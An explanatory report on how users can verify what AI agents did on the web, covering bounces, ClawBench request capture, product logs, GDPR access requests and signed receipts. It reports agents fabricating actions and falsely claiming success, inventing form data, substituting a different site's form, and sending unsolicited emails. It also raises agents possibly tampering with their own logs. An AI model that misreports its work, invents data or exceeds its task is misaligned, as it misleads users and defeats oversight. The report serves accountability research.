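Tekofsky found no sign in the models' reasoning that they meant to deceive anyone. AI Village later reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did. Some of these agents reported actions they had never taken. But a search for stated intentions would miss the Heifer claims, which are easy to catch by reading Heifer's replies.

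Coding agents make a similar mistake. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 of the misleading claims (69.3%) overstated success. One agent reported "Done" after uploading its work to a different place than the task required. The upload had succeeded, much as an email to the wrong address can send without an error.

### What bounces, read receipts and replies prove

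A bounce is an automatic notice that a mail server couldn't deliver a message. It is good evidence that the message was sent and didn't reach that address. It often includes part of the original email, so it can also help show what the agent wrote.

The absence of a bounce is weak evidence that an email was delivered. If the receiving server has a temporary fault, the sending server may keep trying for days before it gives up. Some organisations accept mail for any name at their domain, including names an agent has made up. Others silently discard mail they can't deliver or consider spam, partly because spammers forge sender addresses and a bounce would go to an innocent person. An invented address may also belong to somebody else.

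Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent emails 100 guessed addresses and 20 are right. If half of the 80 wrong addresses produce a bounce, 60 emails don't bounce, and only 20 of those arrived. An email that didn't bounce therefore has a 33% chance of having arrived, up from 20% before the agent checked for bounces. If 95% of wrong addresses produced a bounce, the chance would be 83%. If the agent used a site's form that never passes bounces on, the chance would stay at 20%.

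A read receipt is a notice from the recipient's mail program that someone has opened the message. It shows that the message reached a mailbox and that a program displayed it, but the person may have closed it without reading. A missing receipt means little, since many mail programs don't send receipts and others let the recipient refuse. Some senders instead include a hidden image and record an "open" when it loads, but some mail services load images automatically, so the sender can record an open before anyone has seen the email.

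A personal reply that responds to the content is the best of the three. It shows that someone read the message and often quotes the original text, which gives the user a copy if the reply reaches them. But a reply is proof only of what is written in it, so the user should read the reply itself rather than the agent's summary of it.

### From "Message sent" to approval in advance

In December 2025, the AI Village's goal was to do random acts of kindness. Its agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails, mostly to software developers and educators, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). They checked each one by looking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then for the email in the Sent folder, a procedure they called "Law M".

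Willison used the project's public run logs to reconstruct how Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. In three sessions, the agent filled in the address, the subject and the text, each time noting that it hadn't sent the email yet. In the fourth, it clicked "Send", and the Sent folder went from 58 emails to 59.

The Sent folder is a good check that an email was sent, and the agent needed one. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, an AI-written profile updated in December 2026, lists typing an email and never clicking "Send" among the agent's recurring failures. But the Sent folder doesn't show whether an email arrived. We know this one did because Pike posted it online with a furious comment.

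The project had told the agents to count an act only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. By Christmas Day, the agents had counted 157 acts. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, had replied "Stop," and the only confirmed positive response in the summary came from a chair-caning business.

On 26 December, the project told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. Binksmith, one of its creators, told Willison that the project probably should have given this instruction when the agents began emailing charities.

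By June 2026, the project had replaced this rule with an approval system. Before contacting a person, an agent has to submit the recipient and the text through a "request outreach approval" tool, and staff approve the message only if it would be of substantial value to the recipient. Replies to people who wrote first are exempt. The requests give staff a record of what each agent planned to send and to whom. But the agents still have working mailboxes, so the system relies on them to follow the instruction to request approval.

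### The same mistakes without a sent folder

The AI Village could correct its agents' claims because it had their emails, the replies and the logs of each run. It says its findings prove that such behaviour can happen but don't measure how often it does. It ran one copy of each model, and the models in the 300-email case are now more than a year old, so their error rate is a poor guide to current agents.

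If an agent made the Heifer claim in another charity's chat window, its user might never find out. The claim would be in that charity's support system, perhaps under the user's name, while the user would have only a report that the conversation went well. If an agent invented addresses for an "Email this to a friend" form, the user might not notice because the bounces would go to the site. A "Contact the seller" form prevents this error because the marketplace supplies the seller's address, but the agent can still promise the seller a price the user never agreed to.

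## What can be recorded in the browser: the ClawBench experiment and product logs

A mail program normally keeps a copy of every email it sends. A browser could do the same for web forms, because each submission passes through it, but ordinary browser history contains only page addresses and titles. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a browser setup that does save submissions and used it in *ClawBench* to test whether AI agents could complete 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites.

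### How ClawBench captures the final request

People listed websites they used and suggested errands that involved submitting something. The resulting tasks include ordering food on DoorDash, setting up a meeting poll on Doodle and applying for a flat through Zillow. The agents could have placed real orders and sent real applications, so the researchers had to stop each run just before the final submission.

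A human annotator first did each task in the recording browser and marked the final request, noting its URL pattern, HTTP method and required payload fields. For the Doodle poll, the marked request was a POST to Doodle's scheduling service with four 60-minute time options.

During an agent's run, a Chrome extension and a companion program compared outgoing requests with this description. If a request matched, they saved its payload and blocked it before it reached the site. All other traffic went through, including searches, logins and page loads, so the agent used the real website until the last step.

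The setup recorded a video of the session, a screenshot of each step, the HTTP traffic, the agent's messages, and its clicks and keystrokes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared these records with the annotator's and marked each run as a pass or a fail, with reasons. An agent could take a different route through the site and still pass if it reached an equivalent result.

### How well the blocking and the judging worked

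In a check on the annotators' runs of all 153 tasks, the software blocked the marked request every time and never blocked ordinary page navigation. An appendix states the first result slightly more narrowly, covering only the marked requests that the annotators' runs "reached".

The software made a mistake on at least one run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was buying a cleanser and a serum from the skincare shop Soko Glam, and the run ended while the agent was typing the street address. By then the software had captured a request that matched the description. But the request was only a draft sent by the shop's Shopify checkout, with the address, city and phone number still empty, so it was not proof of a completed order.

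Sonnet 4.6 still did best overall, passing 33.3% of the tasks at an average cost of $7.51 each. Qwen 3.5 passed 26.1%, GLM-5 24.2%, Gemini 3 Flash 19.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 18.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 9.8%, GPT-5.4 6.5% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 3.3%. On 68 of the tasks, all eight models failed. The paper dates from April 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents.

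The pass marks also depend on the judge. Human reviewers agreed with it on 93.46% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 84.97% of GPT-5.4's. When the percentages are converted to counts, the judge passed 10 of GPT-5.4's 153 runs, the reviewers passed 13, and they disagreed on 23. Since 10 plus 13 is 23, they passed none of the same runs. A judge that failed every run would have agreed with the reviewers more often, on 91.5% of runs. For Sonnet 4.6, the judge and reviewers agreed on most passes, with 47 in common out of the judge's 51 and the reviewers' 53.

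A DoorDash task shows one way the judge could go wrong. The instruction asked for a Big Mac and one 20-piece box of McNuggets, and the agent put a 20-piece box in the cart. The judge objected that it should have been two 10-piece boxes, apparently because the annotator had bought those. (The agent failed the task anyway, because it never completed a valid checkout.)

The software intercepted a request in 111 of the 1,224 agent runs, but the judge passed about 215, so at least 104 passes had no captured payload and were based on other evidence, such as screenshots and action logs. The grading rules explain some of these passes. For example, an agent could pass if it did everything correctly up to a phone-verification step that it had no way to complete.

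### What a captured payload establishes

When the software does capture the right request, the payload shows exactly what the browser was about to send. A screenshot of the completed form is weaker evidence because it may cut off a long message, and it doesn't include hidden fields or changes that the page's code makes after the click.

Two of the runs that the judge passed show why a user might want to read the payload. On the site of the charity Make-A-Wish, Sonnet 4.6 entered a phone number that appeared nowhere in the user's details. On the insurance site Insurify, Qwen 3.5 was acting for a user in Toronto and entered the New York ZIP code 10001 after the form rejected a Canadian postcode. Both agents could have truthfully reported that they had filled in the form, and the user would have learned about the invented phone number or the New York ZIP code only by reading the payload.

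A log with no final request is also useful. In 7 of the 26 failed Sonnet 4.6 runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the agent stopped just before submitting. If an agent says it has requested an appointment at a physiotherapy clinic, but a complete log of its session contains no submission to the clinic's form, the user can try again that day instead of waiting a week for a reply.

On the four levels, a captured payload in ClawBench shows that an action was ready to be *sent*. The software blocked the request, so the payload can't show that the site received, accepted or acted on it. Some sites might well have rejected it. The agents typed with 3 to 16 milliseconds between keystrokes, compared with roughly 200 to 270 for the annotators, and produced no mouse movement. Bot filters check for signs like these. As with the honeypots on contact forms, a filter may discard a message and still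 display a thank-you page, and ClawBench would count a run as a pass even if the site would have discarded the message this way.

### Letting the request through and saving the response

A recorder meant for users would let the final request through and save the site's response with the payload. In the clinic example, the record would contain the text about the sore knee, the time it left the browser, the status code, and the page or message that came back. If the response included a ticket number, the user would have it even if the agent didn't copy it. If the clinic used Contact Form 7, the response would also show whether the message was blocked as spam or the email failed to send.

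The record would also help with dropped connections. For the drain pump, it could show whether the browser never sent the order or sent it and got no response. The agent can safely try again only if the browser never sent the order.

A saved response can be misleading. If a spam filter discarded a message, the record may still contain the usual thank-you page. The recorder also can't show what happens after the response.

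A technically minded user can already make such a record when the agent works in their own browser, since Chrome's developer tools can save a tab's network traffic to a file. But they have to start recording before the agent submits anything and then find the right request.

The final request would be hard to find in an ordinary errand, because nobody would have marked it in advance as ClawBench's annotators did. The agents' browsers also sent 177,687 other requests using methods that can change data on a server, or about 145 per run. Of these, 57.1% went to tracking and advertising companies, and another 41.5% were security checks or requests that only read data. Searching for words such as "submit", "checkout" and "payment" wouldn't reliably identify the final request, because 464 of the other requests contained such words and none of them completed a task. A recorder could narrow the search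 by keeping the requests sent within a few seconds of the agent's last click, along with the screenshot from that moment.

A recorder also has to cover sites the user didn't name. When Zillow's bot checks interfered, one agent replaced a rental application with a contact message on a different site, viewit.ca. A recorder set to capture only a Zillow application would miss that message. Many chat windows send messages over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and carries messages in both directions. A recorder that saves only individual HTTP requests will miss those conversations.

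ClawBench leaves some important actions untested. It excludes paid subscriptions, real payments that the researchers couldn't safely intercept, tasks with compulsory phone codes or identity checks, and tasks in which an earlier step already had a permanent effect. A recorder that doesn't block anything wouldn't need these exclusions, but ClawBench doesn't show how well it would capture such actions. A long application that saves each page as the user goes may have no single final request to capture.

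### Passwords, card numbers and tampering

A full log of browser traffic is dangerous to keep because it can contain passwords, card numbers and the cookies that keep a user signed in. ClawBench avoided most of this risk by using an invented person with disposable email addresses and a fake credit card, but real users don't have that protection. In 2023, attackers stole recordings of browser traffic that customers of the login company Okta had uploaded for technical support, and used the session tokens in them to take over some customers' sessions.

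A recorder can leave out some secrets without losing much evidence. OpenAI does something similar for logins in ChatGPT's cloud browser, where a secure form sends the username and password directly to the remote browser. The model doesn't see them and ChatGPT doesn't store them. A recorder can often leave out card numbers too, because many shops embed card fields that belong to a payment company. The number goes to that company in its own request, so the recorder can skip that request and keep the shop's. But it can't remove the sensitive part of a message to a clinic without removing the evidence of what the agent wrote.

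Cua, which makes software that lets agents operate desktops, has chosen to record very little. Cua's *Computer History Agent Integration* describes an optional, encrypted log that is kept on the user's computer and covers seven days by default. The log lists the time of each action, the application and the outcome, but excludes screenshots, typed text and web addresses. If the log was on while an agent contacted the clinic, it might show that the agent did something in a browser at 10:32 and that the action succeeded, but not which site the agent was on or what it typed.

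Cua's design protects better against tampering. Agents can't control what the log captures or get the key that encrypts it, and each event has a sequence number, so a missing number shows a gap in the log. Without protections like these, an agent that can run programs and change files, as OpenClaw can, might alter the record of its own mistakes.

A recorder is still only as trustworthy as the computer it runs on. Malicious software that controls the browser can show the recorder one thing and send the site another. With a cloud browser, the company that runs the agent would normally run the recorder too, so the user would be relying on that company for both. (A signature on the log can show that nobody changed it later, but not that the recorder was honest at the start.)

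*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) compares the security of different web agents by recording what happens on the web page itself. It doesn't rely on the agents' own logs, because these vary between agents and closed commercial products hide their internal steps. The researchers could record this way because they controlled the test pages, but a user can't install a recorder on a clinic's website.

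### When an agent wrongly reports success

The DoorDash run is also ClawBench's example of what it calls false completion. The agent wrote "Both items are correct" and went to the checkout, where the browser sent a request without the cart's identifier, so no order existed. The run clearly shows a request leaving the browser and accomplishing nothing, but it is weaker evidence of a false report, because the agent's remark was about the contents of the cart and came before the checkout. ClawBench doesn't measure how often agents told the user that a failed task had succeeded.

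A user would want to know how often an agent that failed to submit a form says that it did. The false reports described in earlier sections don't supply that rate either. *AgentTell* counted false denials of a disclosure, the figure for coding agents is a share of misleading claims rather than of all reports, and the AI Village ran only one copy of each model.

The answer matters more when agents fail often. Let *s* be the share of tasks an agent completes and *f* the share of its failures that it reports as successes. If it always reports real successes correctly, then:

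P(task succeeded, given a report of success) = *s* / [*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*]

Sonnet 4.6 passed about one in three ClawBench tasks, so out of 300 it would complete about 100 and fail 200. If it reported 10% of those failures as successes (an invented figure), it would make 20 false reports, and 83% of its reports of success would be true. If it reported 50% of the failures as successes, only half of its reports of success would be true. But if an agent completed 90% of its tasks and also reported half of its failures as successes, about 95% of its reports of success would be true. Users may therefore come to trust agents' reports because the agents are more capable, even if they are no better at noticing or admitting failure.

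A browser log would catch some of the false reports. In the case with 100 real successes and 100 false ones, suppose the browser never sent a final request in 60 of the false ones. Checking the log would expose those 60, and 100 of the remaining 140 reports (71%) would be true. Detecting the other 40 false reports would require evidence from the site, because the browser did send a final request in those cases.

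### Whether people can read such a record

A typical Sonnet 4.6 run in ClawBench involved about 60 browser commands and 700 HTTP requests, and few people would read through a log that long. Besides interviewing 16 people, Peng and Li designed a way to present an agent's log to ordinary users.

The researchers first collected material about OpenClaw from official documentation, security notices, threat research, news reports, tutorials and online discussions. They don't say how many items they collected. They used the material to map where risks arise, from installation to removal, and to write realistic scenarios for the interviews. Of the 16 participants, 14 had been drawn to such agents mainly by urgency or social pressure, and 12 sensed a risk but couldn't say concretely what a "skill" (an add-on for the agent) could do. Such users can't easily judge a warning before the agent acts, which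 may be why they wanted to see afterward what it had done.

The resulting prototype, AgentTrace, has five views. They show a timeline of the agent's steps, what it touched, what permissions it had, what prompted each action, and which changes remained after the task. AgentTrace is an interface mock-up, so nobody has yet tested it on a live agent.

Twelve other people tried it on three prepared scenarios. They also inspected the same scenarios with an ordinary chat-style summary and a simplified log, and the order varied between participants.

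| Measure | Summary and simplified log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about what the agent did | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions spotted, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Score for planning a clean-up, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Confidence in judging safety, out of 7 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

These differences are large and probably not due to chance alone, but the printed statistics look too strong. For the first row, the paper gives a p-value of 0.003, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 3 times in 1,000 if the interface made no difference. With 12 people, the paper's reported test result corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01.

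The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were so few participants. AgentTrace was better organised than the simplified log and probably also contained more information, so a plain log with the same details might have provided part of the benefit.

In the three scenarios, the agent got a Python project running, installed a skill, and automated a service on the user's computer. None involved submitting anything to a website. The view of lasting changes could therefore list edited files or programs left running. After an agent submits the clinic's contact form, the lasting change is on the clinic's server, which AgentTrace can't inspect. AgentTrace could still show the final request and the response if something in the browser had saved them.

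### What current products keep

Companies that sell agents already save a good deal about each run, commonly including screenshots and lists of steps. Their product documentation contains little about saving the final request or the site's response.

| Product | How long the record lasts | Export | What it may show of a submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work with the cloud browser | The cloud browser's help page sets no period | From settings on Plus and Pro; unavailable on Business | The conversation and screenshots |
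| Claude in Chrome | Sessions stay in the user's history; on consumer plans, deleted chats leave storage within 30 days | General account export | The conversation and screenshots |
| Gemini in Chrome | Depends on the Keep Activity setting | General account export | Task steps, page context and web address |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Detailed logs last 7 days by default | Export of each session's log | Inputs, actions and screenshots |

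ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026, handles longer tasks and can use the cloud browser. Its cloud conversations sync between devices, while local ones stay on the user's computer. OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app* says that regular chats remain until the user or a workspace policy deletes them, but Work has its own storage terms. The help page for the cloud browser says only that the user's data-control settings apply to information from websites, and doesn't mention a separate record of form contents or server responses.

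According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, users on the Free, Plus and Pro plans and in eligible Edu workspaces can request an export from their settings, but users in Business workspaces can't. Employers may also find little in compliance logs about what an agent submitted. These logs contain prompts and responses but not actions or tool calls, according to *Securing ChatGPT Work*, a guide from the security vendor Harmonic Security. OpenAI's Computer History feature, launched in August, has the same name as Cua's log but is a timeline of the user's own activity across apps and websites (Android Authority, 2026).

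For Claude in Chrome, the saved session is the main record. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says users can reopen side-panel sessions on their other devices, so a screenshot of a completed form may still be available after the browser tab is closed. Anthropic can also keep a screenshot from the automatic safety check that runs before an action, but it stores that copy with its record of the check, not in the user's history. The 30-day figure in the table comes from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumer plans in general.

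Gemini in Chrome can carry out tasks with a feature called auto browse. In *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google tells users to review the agent's plan, which records what the agent intended to do. According to its privacy notice of 26 October 2026, Google collects the steps its systems take to do tasks, along with page context and web addresses from Chrome. These descriptions are too broad to show whether Google saves the contents of a submitted form.

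Google lets users look up saved activity on their Gemini Apps Activity page, though an administrator controls the settings on work and school accounts. The company Magic Mirror Security says that with Keep Activity on, Google keeps Gemini in Chrome data for 3, 18 or 36 months or indefinitely, as the user chooses. With it off, Google keeps the data for about 72 hours and doesn't show it on the activity page. Chrome's history may separately list the pages that auto browse visited, so the user could at least see which clinic's site the agent had opened.

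Copilot Studio, which organisations use to build their own agents, has the most detailed log of the four. A June 2026 Microsoft guide describes a replay made of screenshots, with the type, time and screen position of each action. The log also lists the websites the agent accessed, the credentials it used and the inputs for the task. Those inputs are probably the values the organisation gave the agent to enter, which can differ from what the agent typed. The guide doesn't mention network traffic or the site's responses.

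An administrator can keep these detailed logs forever or set a limit of up to 33,554,432 minutes (almost 64 years). The default is seven days, so a user who gives the clinic a week to reply to a contact form may start looking for the log just as it disappears. The agent's ordinary transcript includes basic logs and screenshots, whatever the administrator chooses for the detailed logs.

A record can also disappear along with the product. OpenAI has retired its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* warns that browsing history doesn't transfer automatically. Someone who used Atlas to contact a few roofers and didn't save the addresses elsewhere may no longer know which ones to call.

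## Asking the site: legal rights of access to what it holds

A browser recording ends with the site's response, so a user who wants to know what happened next has to ask the site. An email or phone call is the best way to start, because a clinic's receptionist, for example, can search an inbox in a minute. Staff can ignore an informal question, but where data protection law applies, the site must answer an access request.

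The EU's law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK kept a similar version after Brexit. The GDPR covers most companies, charities and public bodies, including many outside the EU that sell to people there. It doesn't cover individuals acting for purely personal purposes, so a classifieds site has to answer an access request, but someone using it to sell an old bicycle doesn't.

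### What the site has to disclose

Under Article 15, a user can require an organisation to confirm whether it is processing their personal data, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The Right of Access*. This may be the most useful part for a user whose only evidence that a form went through is the agent's report. If the organisation is processing their data, it must also supply a copy, the first one free, and explain why it holds the data, how long it expects to keep it, and who has received it.

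The copy for the physiotherapy request should include the two sentences about the sore knee, because they are information about the user even though the agent wrote them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly, so a reply saying "we have your name and an enquiry" isn't enough. In *Österreichische Post*, also in 2023, it held that people can normally learn which specific companies received their data. The clinic should therefore name its form builder, and it has to search the data that the form builder holds on its behalf.

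### Deadlines and identity checks

Article 12 gives the organisation one month to reply. It can take up to two more months if the request is complex or the user has sent several, but it must tell the user within the first month. If it has reasonable doubts about who is asking, it can request more information.

An agent's typing errors can create such doubts. If the agent entered "gmial.com" at checkout, the shop has the order under that address, and a request from the user's correct address won't match it. The user can resolve this by quoting the order number and delivery address. A user whose agent gave a relay address should write from that address if the relay service allows it.

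Article 11 covers data that the site can't link to a person. A site doesn't have to collect extra information just to answer access requests. If it can show that it can't identify the user in its data, the right of access doesn't apply unless the user supplies details that make identification possible.

A bare server log line may be hard to obtain through an access request. *Why IP-based Subject Access Requests Are Denied?* (2021) describes researchers who sent the same letter to companies and public bodies, asking for data linked to an IP address. They supplied identity documents when asked and allowed a month for a reply. As the title suggests, such requests tend to fail, even though many privacy policies treat IP addresses as personal data.

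A user whose agent worked in a cloud browser has an even weaker case. Other customers share the browser's IP address, so the site could disclose a stranger's activity. The user needs an identifier unique to their session, such as a cookie value or a random code in the page's URL. A saved network log may contain both.

### California's rules for people without an account

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives the state's residents a similar right, but only against for-profit businesses above a threshold, such as roughly $27 million in annual revenue or personal data on 100,000 consumers or households, so a local roofer is probably exempt.

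A business has 45 days to respond to a CCPA request, and can extend the deadline to 90 days if it tells the person who asked. Spirion's *Verification Under the CCPA Statute* notes that a business can't make people create an account to ask.

The identity check depends on what the user asks for. If the user asks which categories of data the business holds, matching two reliable details may be enough, according to a rule quoted in Prighter's *Verification for Non-Accountholders*. If the user asks for the data itself, such as the text of a message, the business may need to match three details and get a declaration signed under penalty of perjury, according to TrueVault's *Verifying Consumer Privacy Requests*. If the business can't verify the person, it must refuse and explain why.

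The regulations give the example of a shop that verifies a customer's identity by asking for recent purchases or the amount of the last one. Someone whose agent bought a drain pump may know neither, and would need the record they are requesting to answer. If the agent made up a phone number, the user would also fail a check against it, because their real number wouldn't match.

### What to put in the request

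An access request needs no special form. For the clinic, it might read:

> On 12 November 2026, at about 10:32 Berlin time (09:32 UTC), I sent a message through the contact form on your website. It gave my name, this email address and a phone number ending in 417, and began "I would like an appointment". Under Article 15 of the GDPR, please tell me whether you hold this message and send me a copy of all my personal data. Please check the website's saved entries, its spam list and the inbox that receives enquiries. Please also tell me when the message arrived, who has received it and how long you keep such messages.

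The request gives the time in UTC because many servers record times that way. It lists the places to search because the person answering may only know about the inbox. It quotes only the opening words because the form might never have arrived, and the clinic would then learn about the knee from a full quotation.

| Kind of action | What to quote | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Guest purchase | Order number, email address as typed, delivery address, date and amount | The user may not know what the agent typed |
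| Contact form | Email address, phone number, page, time and opening words | A spam filter may have discarded the message |
| Comment or wiki edit | Page, time, exact text, and the name, email address or temporary account used | Nothing may connect the user to an anonymous post |
| Sign-up, unsubscribe or other request | Email address, and the code from an old newsletter | A vote or anonymous report may exist only as a log line |
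| Chat window, marketplace or another person's account | Time, name and email address given, ticket or advert number | The chat may carry no contact details |

Guest orders are the easiest to find because they carry a name and an email address, and shops keep them for tax and accounting. Contact-form messages can also be searched by email address, if the site still has them.

It is harder to prove who wrote an anonymous comment, because anyone can copy a public comment's wording and time into an access request. If the agent gave the site the user's email address, which visitors can't see, a request sent from that address is much more convincing.

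An unsubscribe request may leave a good record. Many senders keep the address on a suppression list, a list of people they must not email, so a reply confirming the user's address is on it shows that the request worked. For the flood alerts, the reply should show whether the subscription is active or still waiting for confirmation.

A shop's software supplier usually holds support chat transcripts on the shop's behalf, so the user should send an access request for a transcript to the shop. The user can also send an access request to the company that runs the agent, asking for the session's screenshots and step logs.

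### How organisations answer

The largest of these studies, *GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat* (2020), tested how about 341 organisations handled requests for personal data. Nearly all of them were among the most popular websites in their category. The researchers couldn't get data from 36.14% of them. Of those that handled the request, 88.6% met the deadline, and they took 16.4 days on average. Many sent files that were hard to interpret.

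A later study, *Needle in the Haystack* (Pöhn, Mörsdorf and Hommel, 2023), had somewhat more encouraging results. Only a few sites sent no data, although some still compiled the data by hand, which took longer.

A reply can also be incomplete without the user being able to tell. In California, *Lessons in VCR Repair* (2023) compared what 109 Android apps sent over the network with what their developers disclosed. Of the 69 developers who gave a substantive answer, all but one supplied specific data, but 80% of those 69 apps had collected identifiers that the developers left out. A user with a captured final request could compare it with the site's reply to see whether the site had omitted the message.

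Regulators are more positive than the researchers. In their joint review for the European Data Protection Board, EDPB (2025), 1,185 organisations answered a questionnaire, and about two thirds of the participating authorities rated compliance as average to high. This is weaker evidence than the results of real requests, because the organisations were describing their own practice to a regulator. The review also found that some relied too heavily on exceptions to reject requests automatically, as heise online's *GDPR* reports. Larger and more experienced organisations seemed to comply better, so users may have less success with a small business such as a roofer.

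None of these studies gives a success rate for access requests about a message sent once through a small clinic's form. They mostly concern large sites or apps, where the requester often had an account.

Organisations also send data to the wrong people. Pavur and Knerr demonstrated this in 2019. With Knerr's consent, Pavur, her fiancé, wrote to more than 150 organisations in her name. Of the 83 known to hold data about her, 24% sent it without checking who was asking. In 2022, Di Martino and colleagues retested 40 organisations from an experiment two years earlier. Of those that had been vulnerable, 53% hadn't fixed their procedures, and 27% of the others had potentially weakened theirs. In the study of 341 organisations, almost half of those that handled the request had flaws in how they identified the requester or sent the data.

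A shop may have a good reason to ask a customer who checked out as a guest for more proof of identity, because the order contains a home address and anyone who has seen the order number could be making the request.

### Whether checking on an agent is a proper reason

Users generally don't have to explain why they want their data. But the GDPR lets an organisation refuse, or charge for, a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", and companies have argued that this includes requests made for purposes other than data protection.

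In *FT v DW* (2023), a patient who suspected a dentist of malpractice wanted a free copy of the treatment records. The Court of Justice ruled that the dentist had to provide it, even though the patient's reason had nothing to do with data protection. *Position paper on the proposed amendments to the GDPR* (2026), from the German employers' association BDA, objects to this line of cases because German companies could previously reject requests whose purpose was obviously unrelated to data protection.

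The main ruling on abusive access requests is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026). A man in Austria had subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run German optician, and sent an access request 13 days later. The company refused, citing reports that he routinely subscribed to newsletters, asked for his data and then claimed compensation. He denied any abuse and demanded at least €1,000.

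On 19 March 2026, the Court held that even a first request can be excessive, according to its abstract of *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026). The company must show that the person had an abusive intention, such as artificially creating the conditions for a compensation claim. The Court said this applies only in exceptional cases. Relevant facts include whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided it, how soon the request followed, and how they behaved. A record of many requests followed by compensation claims can help show that intention. The German court still had to decide whether the man had acted abusively.

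A user's request to see what the clinic received from an agent should not count as abusive under this test. The Court contrasts abuse with wanting to know about the processing and verify that it is lawful, and the EDPB says the right is meant to let people check the legality and accuracy of their data. Checking whether an agent typed the right phone number closely fits that purpose. Even a request made 13 days after sign-up would be unremarkable if the user could explain that no confirmation had arrived.

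It is riskier for an agent to send an access request after every errand. The number of requests isn't decisive, but a user whose agent joins dozens of mailing lists and then threatens to sue each sender would closely resemble the man in the case.

The ruling also confirms that users can claim compensation for harm caused by a wrongful refusal, and that uncertainty about whether a company has processed their data can count as harm. They must prove that they actually suffered the harm, and their own conduct must not have been its main cause. It is unclear how a court would treat conduct by the user's agent.

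Sites also have reasonable complaints about access requests. A small shop may have to search several systems by hand for a message that brought it no income. Morgan Lewis' *The eData Guide to GDPR* points out that a careless answer can expose other people's data and lead to further requests or fines. A law-firm article on Mondaq says many organisations are seeing more requests made for tactical advantage, but that *Brillen Rottler* is unlikely to help them much in ordinary cases. Most companies won't have the kind of public evidence that the optician had.

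### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the rule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The draft, as quoted in another Mondaq article, would let organisations reject or charge for requests when someone abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Organisations would have to prove the abuse only to a "reasonable level".

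That wording could hurt a user who wants evidence of a guest order for a refund claim, because the shop could argue that a refund has nothing to do with data protection. According to the article, the shop would still have to show abuse. But EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the proposal would weaken a central tool for uncovering unlawful processing. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes a trade-union study that applied the amendments to past cases. In one, Uber drivers used access requests to find out how the company's systems affected their work, and won a disclosure order from an Amsterdam court in 2023. The study argues that the amendments would make such cases harder to win.

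EU governments have moved towards a narrower change. The Council of the EU's draft *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, dated 22 June 2026, replaces the phrase about other purposes with an "abusive intention" that the organisation must demonstrate, a test close to the one in *Brillen Rottler*. It also appears to drop the lower standard of proof. However, it adds requests intended to "adversely affect a judicial procedure" as an example of abuse, and a company facing a lawsuit might try to stretch that to cover ordinary evidence-gathering.

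The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but talks can't start until the European Parliament has one too, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Parliament's position is due in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Until the two sides agree, the current law and the Court's reading of it apply.

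### What "we hold nothing" proves

If the clinic replies that it holds no data about the user, the agent's message may never have arrived, or a spam filter may have discarded it. The clinic may also have received the message and since deleted it, or searched under the user's correct email address when the agent had mistyped it. Staff can also be wrong. In Pavur and Knerr's experiment, about 5% of the organisations that held data on Knerr said they had none.

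In the earlier contact-form example, the chance that the request had arrived was 56% after a week of silence. Suppose the clinic always replies that it holds nothing when a request didn't arrive, and gives the same reply for about 20% of requests that did, because of deletions and poor searches. That reply then lowers the chance to about 20%. If the clinic overlooks or has deleted half of the requests that arrived, the chance falls only to 39%.

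A reply that includes the message is much stronger evidence. It shows that the site received and stored the text, and the user can compare it with what the agent reported.

"We can't identify you" and "we hold nothing" are different answers, and the user should ask which one the site means. If the site can't identify the user, the user can send more details. If it says it holds nothing, it is worth asking which systems the staff searched, which address they searched for, and how long each system keeps data. UK law requires only a reasonable and proportionate search, so a small business may not have looked in old backups.

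Timing matters most for logs, which a small site may delete after about two weeks. A user who waits a month to ask may be told, truthfully, that the clinic holds nothing about a message it did receive. The GDPR doesn't require a site to keep data in case someone asks for it, but once a request arrives, EU regulators expect the site to deal with it before routine deletion removes the data. A user who needs the data for a legal claim can also ask the site under Article 18 to keep it.

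## Receipts signed by the site or by a third party

If the physiotherapy clinic says it has no record, the user can send it a screenshot or a saved payload, but the clinic has only the user's word that either is genuine. A signed receipt would be harder to dispute, though how much it proves depends on who signed it.

The signer computes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true.

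### Receipts from the agent's side

Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, proposes a software layer between an agent and its tools. Whenever the agent uses a tool, the layer writes a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and the result. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. A service on the agent's side then signs the receipt.

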